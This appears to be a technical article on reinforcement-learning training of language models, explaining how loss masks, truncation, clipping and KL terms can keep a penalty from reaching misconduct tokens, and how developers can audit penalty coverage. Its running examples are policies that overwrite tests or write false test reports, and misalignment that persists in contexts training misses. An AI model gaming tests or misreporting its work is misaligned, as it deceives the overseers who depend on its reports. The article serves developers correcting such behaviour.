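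Without a mask, the penalised response pushes the test file's logit by −1.732 × 0.75 = −1.30. The honest responses add −3 × 0.577 × 0.25 = −0.43, because making the honest option more likely makes the test file less likely. With the mask, only the −0.43 remains, a quarter of the unmasked total.

The mask leaves a share of the push equal to the behaviour's probability, as with the residual push against truncation. If the policy opened the test file in 1% of rollouts, about 1% of the push would remain. The effect is therefore weakest when a developer is trying to remove the last few cases. It also requires honest responses that reach the same decision point in the same context, and these are uncommon in long agent runs.

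Training on one response changes the likelihood of another even when their contexts are similar but not identical. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, made a single GRPO update on eight responses to one mathematics question and measured how much more likely the correct responses became. They then repeated this with every negative advantage set to zero, which removes the penalties much as a mask would. For many questions the correct responses gained far more without the penalties, but for some they gained less. According to their analysis, penalising a token lowers the likelihood of a correct response most when the model represents the two similarly.

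*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in search agents. Late in training, one update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the sampled questions. By then about 60% of the wrong responses began with a correct search, so penalising those responses also discouraged correct searches. A penalty can therefore make similar text less likely, whether that text is good or bad.

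### A toy model with one shared weight

Suppose a behaviour can occur in two contexts, and the loss mask covers one of them. In each context, the behaviour's logit is the sum of a weight shared by both contexts and a weight specific to that context. All weights start at 0, so the behaviour has a probability of 0.50 in both contexts.

The policy shows the behaviour in the trained context and gets an advantage of −1. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 1 − p, or 0.5. With a step size of 1, the shared weight and the trained context's own weight each fall by 0.5.

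| | Trained context | Masked context, with the shared weight | Masked context, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change in logit | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Probability after | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

If training continues, the behaviour's logit in the masked context always falls half as far as in the trained one. When the behaviour reaches 1% in the trained context, it is still at 9% in the masked context. Further progress is slow because the policy now rarely shows the behaviour in the trained context, where a penalty could act on it. A developer who checks only the trained context would think the problem was nearly solved.

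Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, give the general formula. If hᵢ is the gradient of token i's log-probability and η is the step size, a small update changes that log-probability by about

η · Aᵢ · ‖hᵢ‖² + η · Σⱼ Aⱼ · ⟨hᵢ, hⱼ⟩

where the sum runs over all other tokens j. The first term is the direct push, which a mask removes. The second term comes from the other tokens, and its size depends on how far their gradients overlap with token i's. It can have either sign. If the update instead rewards a harmless action that uses the shared weight, with an advantage of +1, the masked behaviour rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

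In a real model the second term is large. Zhang and colleagues studied distillation, in which a stronger model scores each token that a weaker one writes. When they updated on one token alone, its probability almost always moved in the direction of its advantage. In ordinary training, with many tokens per update, it did so only about half the time. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result in reinforcement learning, where slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 became more likely after one step.

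Direct pushes can still be useful despite these results. A direct push has the same sign every time the behaviour is penalised, so it can add up over many steps. A masked token gets only the effects of other tokens, which are less predictable because they vary with the batch.

The clearest case of useful spillover is *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to stop slipping into the wrong language. The method finds the first wrong-language token in a response and trains only on the most probable candidates for that position. Wrong-language tokens outside this set also became less likely, though they got no direct training signal. Choo and colleagues suspect that the model has components specific to each language, so suppressing some of a language's tokens weakens the others. However, the untrained tokens were alternatives at the same position, in the same context as the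 trained ones. A masked command in a different kind of rollout has less in common with the text that the penalty acts on.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

Several experiments have trained on some of a response's tokens and then tested the whole model. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, selected tokens by *entropy*, which measures how undecided the policy is about the next token:

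H = −Σ p · log p

Wang and colleagues kept the policy gradient only for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Entropy here is calculated from the probabilities of all possible next tokens. High-entropy tokens are often words such as "however" or "suppose", where the reasoning can take a new direction. Low-entropy tokens mostly finish a word or formula that the model has already begun.

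Training on only 20% of tokens, rather than all of them, raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for Qwen3-32B, from 61.4% to 64.4% for the 14B model and from 53.7% to 54.2% for the 8B model. Training the 8B model on only the other 80% made it much worse.

This is partly because the masked tokens contribute little to the gradient. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produce a gradient four times as large as that of all tokens together, while tokens above 0.8 produce a gradient half as large as that of all tokens together. A subset can produce a larger gradient than the whole because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel.

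Later results are mixed. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on only the high-entropy tokens gave nearly the same average score as training on all tokens (34.35% against 34.39%), but a lower score on AIME (1.8% against 5.8%). In a separate comparison, training on a random 20% of tokens gave 42.6%, against 43.6% for all tokens. When the tokens were chosen for having attention spread most widely over the context, five of eight runs collapsed.

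*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the entropy mask in three ways on the same base model. The accuracy columns average three late checkpoints, and the last column gives the share of AIME 2024 responses that reached the 20,480-token limit without an answer. All figures are percentages.

| Tokens in the loss | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 | 4.6 |
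| Top 20%, with Wang and colleagues' script | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 10.9 |
| Top 20% of each batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 | 6.6 |
| Top 20% of each response | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 | 25.5 |

The last two rows use the same settings as the first except for the mask. Each row is a single run. Training on all tokens with three different orderings of the data gave MATH500 scores with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, so the accuracy differences between rows are uncertain.

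The unanswered responses are more relevant to a penalty because these runs included DAPO's gradual length penalty. Running on to the length limit was therefore penalised, yet it became more common under all three masks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to masking the tokens that close the reasoning and state the answer, which have low entropy. Masking removes the updates from correct responses that would make these tokens more likely. The high-entropy tokens stayed in the loss, but their indirect effect did not compensate for the missing updates.

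The accuracy results show that a policy can learn to reason well without a direct gradient on most of its tokens, but not that it would unlearn misconduct in the same way. In mathematics, the high-entropy tokens set the direction of the reasoning and the masked ones mostly follow from it, so training still acts on the choices that matter. A random mask, like FoldAct's random skipping of turns, doesn't permanently exempt any tokens from the gradient.

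An entropy mask could easily drop the token where the policy chooses to misbehave. In Wang and colleagues' sample of reasoning text, the entropy cutoff for the top 20% of tokens was 0.672. A choice between two tokens exceeds that only if each has a probability of about 0.40 or more. If the command that overwrites the tests begins with a token at 0.30 and the only alternative has 0.70, the entropy is 0.61. The mask then drops that token and the nineteen predictable ones after it, so coverage is zero. If the policy overwrote the tests 90% of the time, the entropy would be 0.33, and the mask would still drop the first token.

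Real choices have more than two options, and the cutoff would differ for agents. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) also warn in *ResT* that tool use differs from mathematics. When a program scores tool calls against a correct answer, the reward depends mostly on tool names and parameters, which have low entropy. Lin and colleagues give these tokens more weight instead of masking them.

### Can a model behave differently where training does not reach?

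A penalty in one context may not be enough, because a model often acts differently in other contexts, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of code with hidden security flaws and ordinary helpful chat. Training on flawed code alone can make a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions. This rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training data. A mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes had a similar effect. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

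In these mixtures, the data taught bad behaviour in one context, whereas a masked context gets no training. Another of their experiments is closer to masking. They first trained the model on insecure code only, then on 10,000 examples of good chat. After the chat training, misaligned answers to plain questions almost disappeared. The rate with the coding prompt also fell, but at 0.41% it was still ten times the rate for plain questions.

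This result supports both sides, because good training in one context carried over to another, but less completely. An ordinary test would not have detected the difference. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, without a penalty or a loss mask, so we can't use the ratio of ten to predict how much of a behaviour would remain after training with a mask.

In the toy model, a penalty's effect on a masked behaviour depends on how much of that behaviour relies on weights shared between contexts. A context's own weight can affect the behaviour only if the model can tell the contexts apart, and some masks make this easier than others.

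| Why the tokens are masked | What sets the masked context apart | Where a penalty still acts on similar text |
|---|---|---|
| The software skips turns at random | Nothing | The same turn in other rollouts |
| The training and inference engines disagree | Usually nothing the policy can see | The same command in other rollouts |
| The history was rewritten later | Little, since the rewrite is still to come | Short runs that needed no rewrite |
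| The response hit the length limit | Often a long record of failed attempts | Long responses that just managed to finish |
| Developers don't train on the simulated user | A separate role and instructions | Nowhere in that role |

Indirect pressure is probably most reliable in the first rows and least reliable in the last, but no known experiment has compared these masks on the same penalised behaviour.

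### KL and entropy terms with a mask of their own

A training loss often includes a KL term, which keeps the policy close to a reference model, or an entropy bonus, which favours varied outputs. The software may apply these terms to a different set of tokens than the policy loss. If either term covers tokens that the policy loss leaves out, it can change their probabilities even though the penalty cannot.

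A KL term can undo the indirect effect of a penalty. In the toy model, the penalty lowered the masked behaviour from 0.50 to 0.38 through the shared weight. If the KL term covers both contexts and the reference model has the behaviour at 0.50, the term raises the masked context's own weight, and no penalty counteracts it there. With enough training, the behaviour returns to 0.50 in the masked context, while the penalty keeps it down in the trained one. This would not happen if the KL term covered only unmasked tokens.

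An entropy bonus makes very likely tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, so it would weaken a masked behaviour that had become nearly certain but could strengthen one that had become rare. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an entropy bonus on every token and the 80/20 mask on the policy gradient as two separate baselines. If a run combined them, the bonus would be the only direct influence on the four fifths of tokens that the mask excludes. Wang and colleagues used neither a KL term nor an entropy bonus, and they argue that a uniform bonus disturbs low-entropy tokens that should stay predictable.

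Some loss terms select tokens by how training has just changed their probability. To keep good searches from becoming less likely, Deng, Li and colleagues add a term that activates when an action's likelihood falls and applies only to the tokens responsible. If a developer also applied such a term to penalised actions, it would work against the drop in probability that the penalty was meant to cause.

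## How can one check which tokens a penalty reached?

A developer can take a sample of rollouts, mark the tokens that carried out the misconduct, and record each one's final loss coefficient, which is the number that multiplied its gradient. The penalty's coverage is the share of these tokens with a negative coefficient, and the rest of the record shows why the penalty missed the others. Logs of rewards and advantages aren't enough, because a mask may later cancel a correct advantage. The developer can confirm the result with two small experiments, one that compares gradients and one that runs a single training step.

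### Marking the misconduct

The audit should start from the rollouts as the policy sampled them, because some software drops all of a prompt's responses before training. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, the reference manual for the GRPO code in NeMo RL, describes a *dynamic sampling* option that keeps only prompts whose responses receive different rewards. If every response to a prompt overwrites the tests and they all receive the same reward, none of them enters the training batch, and an audit that starts from the batch would miss them.

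Monitors usually quote the offending text, so an auditor has to find the matching tokens. The search should cover only tokens that the policy sampled, because the transcript may contain other copies of the text. In the earlier example of the false test report, the tool displays the same sentence that the policy writes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) builds its loss mask from message roles instead of string positions, and the same roles can limit the search. Hugging Face describes a library called renderers that records which message each token belongs to.

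It helps to label the first token of each span separately, since the choice to misbehave often falls there.

Tokens in one response usually share a mask and an advantage, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of responses than to the number of tokens. With 100 responses and a coverage of 25%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, whereas treating 1,000 tokens as independent would give 1.4 points.

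### What to record for each token

| Field | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Source (policy, prompt, tool or inserted text) | A mask of 0 is normal for a tool's token but needs a reason for the policy's own |
| Mask, with the reason for any 0 | Truncation, frozen history, a stability mask or a bug |
| Advantage | 0 in an equal-reward group; positive if the response still beat its group |
| Probability ratio | How far the token has drifted since sampling |
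| Clipping state | Whether clipping switched the gradient off |
| Final loss coefficient | Whether the penalty acted on the token, and how strongly |

Training software often multiplies several masks into one. The combined mask doesn't show which of them removed a token, so the audit needs each mask separately.

The safest way to get the coefficient is to read it from the gradient computation, where it is minus the derivative of the policy loss with respect to the token's log-probability. In PyTorch, calling `retain_grad()` on the tensor of log-probabilities before the backward pass keeps that derivative. It reflects the effects of the mask, the ratio, the clipping and the normaliser, however the code combines them.

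The developer can then multiply the logged fields together and compare the two numbers. A mismatch suggests a bug. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes one in TRL, where a wrong line in a correction to the KL term replaced each token's ratio with an average over the sequence. The loss kept falling, and nobody noticed the error until a contributor compared the code with DeepSeek's published method. Because this bug was in the KL term, it helps to read the derivative twice, once for the policy loss and once for the whole loss.

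Fused kernels, which merge several operations to save time, may never produce a separate tensor of log-probabilities, so one may have to switch them off for the audit. If the software splits a batch into smaller pieces, it may rescale the loss on each piece, which changes the size of the coefficient but not its sign.

### A case with 1,000 flagged tokens

Suppose a monitor flags 100 commands in 100 responses, each ten tokens long. The audit gives the following counts.

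| What happened to the tokens | Number | Mask | Advantage | Clipped | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a truncated response | 420 | 0 | Negative | No | 0 |
| In frozen history | 180 | 0 | Negative | No | 0 |
| In an equal-reward group | 90 | 1 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Clipped | 60 | 1 | Negative | Yes | 0 |
| Penalised | 250 | 1 | Negative | No | Negative |

Coverage is 250/1,000, or 25%.

A log of advantages alone would greatly overstate how many tokens the penalty reached. Every row except the equal-reward groups has a negative advantage, and those rows contain 910 tokens, or 91% of all tokens. Counting only those with a mask of 1 leaves 310, or 31% of all tokens, and only the final coefficient gives the correct figure of 25%. *SynPlanResearch-R1* gave unfinished rollouts a reward of −0.2 and then a mask of 0, so a check of advantages alone would wrongly count their tokens too.

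The choice of denominator matters just as much. If the audit counted only flagged tokens inside the loss, it would find 400 and report 62.5% coverage, because it would leave out the 600 masked tokens.

Even the correct figure can overstate the penalty's effect. The first three causes did not affect 31 of the 100 commands. If the clipped tokens include the first token of 24 of those 31, the penalty acted on the first token of only 7 commands. The other covered tokens contribute little to the push, as in the IcePop example, so it is useful to report first-token coverage alongside the overall figure.

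In real data the causes overlap. Suppose 120 of the truncated tokens had also been in equal-reward groups. Putting truncated responses back into the loss would then recover 300 tokens instead of 420, and raise coverage to 55% instead of 67%. The log should therefore keep every cause that applies to a token, even if the summary lists only one.

### What each cause calls for

Truncation excludes more penalised tokens than any other cause in this case, and it is probably the easiest to fix. The developer can keep flagged responses in the loss even when they are truncated, or mask only the part of the advantage that comes from correctness. Raising the length limit also works if most of these responses would have finished with more tokens.

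For frozen history, the software has to save each segment's context and train on the earlier segments too, as CompactionRL does.

When all responses in a group have the same reward, the group needs a response with a different one. Sampling more responses or changing the mix of prompts may produce an honest response. Developers can also bypass the group comparison. NeMo RL can replace the advantage of a message that contains an invalid tool call or malformed reasoning with a negative value that the developer sets. This would penalise the message's tokens even if every response in the group made the same mistake, unless dynamic sampling had already removed the group.

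For clipped tokens, the developer can check whether the inference engine samples the command less often in the next batch. If it doesn't, the likely fix is to reduce the disagreement between the two engines or widen the bound.

Three more causes don't occur in this case but need a place in the log:

- A flagged token can have a positive coefficient if its response still scored above the group's mean. The remedy is a deduction large enough to bring the response below the mean.
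- Some methods choose tokens within a penalised response. *TTPO* (2026) keeps the half with the highest scores and uses low probability as a sign of error, so that it spares tokens that are fine in themselves. But a policy that overwrites tests habitually gives that command a high probability, so the mask could spare the command too.
- A policy token may have a mask of 0 for no recorded reason. That is probably a bug.

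### Checks that cost almost nothing

Simple checks can find many faulty masks before a run begins, though a full audit takes more work. These checks are useful because a faulty run can look healthy. Lambert's *Lecture 4* lists wrong masking among the silent mistakes that are harder to find than errors in the mathematics.

Verma recommends three assertions, tests that stop the program if they fail. The mask must be as long as the token sequence, contain only zeros and ones, and contain at least one 1. For agents, Verma adds rules about which spans should be 0 and which should be 1.

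| Check | Fault it catches | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and tokens have equal length | Many re-encoding errors | A shift that leaves the length unchanged |
| Every value is 0 or 1 | Masks that the code added instead of multiplying | A 0 in the wrong place |
| At least one 1 | Missing template markers | One empty response in a batch, if the check runs on the whole batch |
| Tool, user and system text is all 0 | Training on text from outside the policy | Policy text that is also 0 |
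| The policy's tool calls are all 1 | Calls that never get a gradient | A later mask that cancels them |

The last column explains why Verma also wants someone to look at the mask. The developer decodes one trajectory, displays the mask over the text, and confirms that it selects exactly the assistant's spans, which Verma says takes thirty seconds. A shifted mask passes the first three assertions, but the overlay would show the first token of a tool's output as selected. An overlay used to check a penalty should colour tokens by their final coefficient, because a correct mask doesn't guarantee that the coefficient is negative.

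Verma lists seven checks to run before using a new set-up. One is to encode and decode an example. Another is to compare the output for one prompt before and after the trainer sends new weights to the inference engine. If the weights don't transfer, the policy that generates the rollouts never changes, so a penalty can't affect the rollouts.

During the run, the log should include the share of flagged responses that each setting drops, alongside the share of the whole batch it drops, which Verma recommends tracking.

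*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, in use at Amazon, that rebuilds the expected tokens and labels of every training example from the model's official template and requires an exact match. Across five models and three training frameworks, the whole system found 61 problems, 32 of which raised no error. Twelve of the 61 concerned tokens or loss masks, and eleven of those raised no error. With GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, the mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the model didn't learn to stop.

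Wen and colleagues also test their own checks. Where a tolerance might hide a fault, their system plants that fault in a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects the fault. A developer auditing a penalty can do the same by shifting a correct mask by one place, or setting it to zero over one flagged command, and confirming that the reported coverage drops. Wen and colleagues' data check covers supervised training, which has no advantages or penalties to trace.

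### Comparing gradients with and without the penalty

The log shows what the software computed for each token, and an experiment can show whether changing the penalty changes the update. Keeping the weights and rollouts fixed, the developer computes the gradient, changes the penalty on one rollout, and recomputes the gradient. This requires saved rollouts that can go through training again. slime, the framework behind CompactionRL, includes this kind of replay in the workflows it tests.

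In GRPO, checking a penalty's reach by changing the *reward* can give a misleading result. Suppose a mask covers the whole fourth response in the group with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1, and that this response would earn 1 without the penalty because its altered tests pass. Removing the penalty then makes all four rewards equal, so the honest responses lose their advantages of +0.577. The gradient changes a great deal, even though the mask had kept the penalty from reaching the misconduct.

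To isolate the direct effect, the developer should leave the other advantages alone and set the *advantage* to zero on the flagged tokens only. If S is the flagged span and cₜ the loss coefficient, this removes

Σ cₜ · ∇log π(yₜ | everything before yₜ), summed over t in S

from the direction of the update. If a mask covers the span, every cₜ is already zero and the gradient stays the same. Running both versions separates the penalty's direct effect from what it does through the baseline.

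Two identical runs on the same hardware can still give slightly different gradients, so the test needs a threshold. Wen and colleagues measure the relative difference

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the gradient under test and g_ref a trusted reference. They measure s between two identical runs and again between low and high precision, and a component fails if its s exceeds four times the larger result. In the runs they examined, steps without a known defect stayed at or below 3.44 times that noise, while failing steps with a known defect reached at least 4.35 times. The gap is narrow, so a developer should measure the noise afresh for each set-up. A batch containing only one group also helps, because twenty tokens could disappear in the gradient of a million.

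A penalty can change the gradient without making the update oppose the misconduct, so the developer can also compute the gradient of the span's log-probability and take its cosine with the update direction. A negative cosine means that a small step would make the span less likely. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for rewards that give each token its own credit. It computes each gradient with one weighted backward pass at a fixed checkpoint, then repeats the comparison with the same credits shuffled among the tokens. For a penalty, shuffling would show whether its position matters or whether negative values anywhere in the response would have the same effect. The paper warns that shuffling can also change the gradient's size, so it is better to compare directions.

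### One training step on a planted example

The most direct test is to update a copy of the model on a single response that contains a known penalised span. The developer writes or selects the response, gives it a negative advantage, takes a step, and measures the span's log-probability, which should fall. The developer then restores the weights and repeats the step with the span masked.

| Tokens in the loss | Expected change in the span's log-probability |
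|---|---|
| The whole response | A fall |
| Everything except the span | Usually a smaller change, possibly in either direction |
| None | Exactly zero |

The second row may be nonzero because other tokens share weights with the span. The third row is a control, since any change there must come from something other than the policy gradient.

Suppose one logit decides whether a command begins, and the policy gives the command a probability of 0.30. With an advantage of −1.732 and a step size of 0.1, the logit falls by 0.1 × 1.732 × 0.7, or 0.12, and the probability falls to about 0.275. With the mask on, the probability stays at 0.30.

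The update should contain only the planted response. In a full batch, the effects of other tokens can hide the direct push, as Zhang, Liao and colleagues found in their distillation experiments.

The step also has to be large enough to change the weights after rounding. Many models store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with few significant digits, so a small update can leave a weight unchanged. In one set-up with a learning rate of 0.000005, Wen and colleagues found that 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their value, while the loss looked normal. Using 32-bit weights for the test avoids this. If halving the step size roughly halves the change in log-probability, the step is in a sensible range.

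For a large model, the developer can train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studies the first gradient step of an 8-billion-parameter model this way, with the adapter initialised exactly as it is at the start of training. This method suits a run that will use an adapter. For other runs, it tests the mask and the sign of the penalty but doesn't reproduce the real update.

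**Momentum** can spoil the test. TRL uses the AdamW optimiser by default, which moves the weights along a running average of past gradients:

average ← 0.9 × average + 0.1 × new gradient

If a steady gradient drops to zero, the next step is still about 90% as large as the last one, and the tenth is about 35% as large. A masked span can therefore become less likely during a live run because of earlier batches. Weight decay, which shrinks weights regardless of the gradient, can also change the span's probability, although TRL sets it to zero by default.

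Starting AdamW with a fresh state causes the opposite problem. AdamW divides the average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size, so the first step moves almost every weight that has a gradient by about the full learning rate. A penalty that averaging has made twenty times weaker would then look as strong as a full one. Plain gradient descent, without momentum or weight decay, avoids both problems.

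### What training libraries record

TRL logs averages such as the share of responses that hit the length limit, the share of samples in equal-reward groups, and the share of tokens that clipping affects at each bound. Lambert's checklist treats a clipped share above 50% as a sign that the policy is changing too fast. These averages cover all responses, so they can look normal even when the values for the flagged responses are abnormal.

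TRL can also log samples of prompts and responses, and a reward function can add its own columns and metrics. The function receives the response's token IDs, so it is a good place to record the flagged span and whether the response was complete. It can't record the final coefficient because it runs before TRL computes the advantages and the loss. The TRL manual doesn't describe a log of masks, advantages and coefficients for individual tokens.

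The settings also need checking, because a mask can be on by default. When TRL generates text with the inference engine vLLM, its current default masks every response whose probability ratio between the training engine and vLLM exceeds 3. The manual lists no logged metric that counts these responses.

NeMo RL counts more of the samples it drops. One function masks marked samples and returns their number. Another masks responses on which the engines disagree too much, then reports how many it masked and what percentage of them were correct. It could just as easily report the percentage that contained misconduct. NeMo RL can also save each step's training data to a file, but not when its companion library, NeMo Gym, handles the logging.

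NeMo RL's message-level penalties also return metrics, but these can't show which tokens a penalty reached, because the penalties overwrite advantages without changing the loss mask. Another set of NeMo RL penalties reduces the reward to zero for faults such as duplicated reasoning or an empty final answer. These penalties have no effect on a rollout that already earned 0 for failing the task.

verl offers a convenient place for the audit. Its policy-loss function receives the old and new log-probabilities, the advantages and the response mask together, and returns a set of metrics along with the loss. A developer who also passes in the flagged spans could compute coverage there at every step. Rollouts that the software dropped earlier would still need a separate count.

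### Published audits

No known published audit measures how much of a penalised behaviour the penalty reached. The token audit of the terminal agent T1 examined only tokens in the loss.

*Entropy-Gated Selective Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the closest figure. In responses with a negative advantage, 97.8% of the gradients on low-entropy tokens were negative. This figure covers all the confident tokens in wrong answers, rather than only those showing a marked behaviour. The method also shrinks the gradients of such tokens to an average of 11% of their full size. A token can therefore count as reached even though the penalty hardly affects it, so an audit should report the average size of the coefficients as well as their sign.

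Developers have audited which text their graders received. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an automatic scan of OpenAI's past training runs. The scan found that some graders had received the policy's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, although OpenAI had meant to keep it out of the grading. The review also says that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. These scans looked for unintended pressure on text, whereas a coverage audit looks for intended pressure that is missing. They show that a developer can search old runs for such errors if the logs still exist.

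### Reading the result

If coverage is low and the behaviour persists, the developer should first correct the mask and repeat the training with everything else unchanged. Low coverage shows only that the direct pressure was missing, and the repeat run tests whether that is why the behaviour persisted.

If coverage is low but the behaviour has disappeared, indirect effects may have removed it. But it may be gone only where the penalty applied, so the developer should measure it separately in long responses, after history rewrites, and wherever else the mask was 0.

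If coverage is close to 100% and the behaviour persists, masking and truncation are probably not the cause. The coefficients may be too small, as they can be for a short command in a very long response. The behaviour may be too rare in training for the policy to learn from it, or users may trigger it in situations that training never included.

The monitor may also miss many cases, and coverage doesn't measure this because it counts only flagged spans. Suppose the penalty acts on all 250 flagged tokens with an advantage of −1.732, for a total of −433. Suppose the monitor also misses 500 tokens of the same misconduct, in responses that pass their altered tests, and these tokens have an advantage of +0.577. They add +289, which cancels two thirds of the penalty even though coverage is 100%. To find such cases, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged rollouts.
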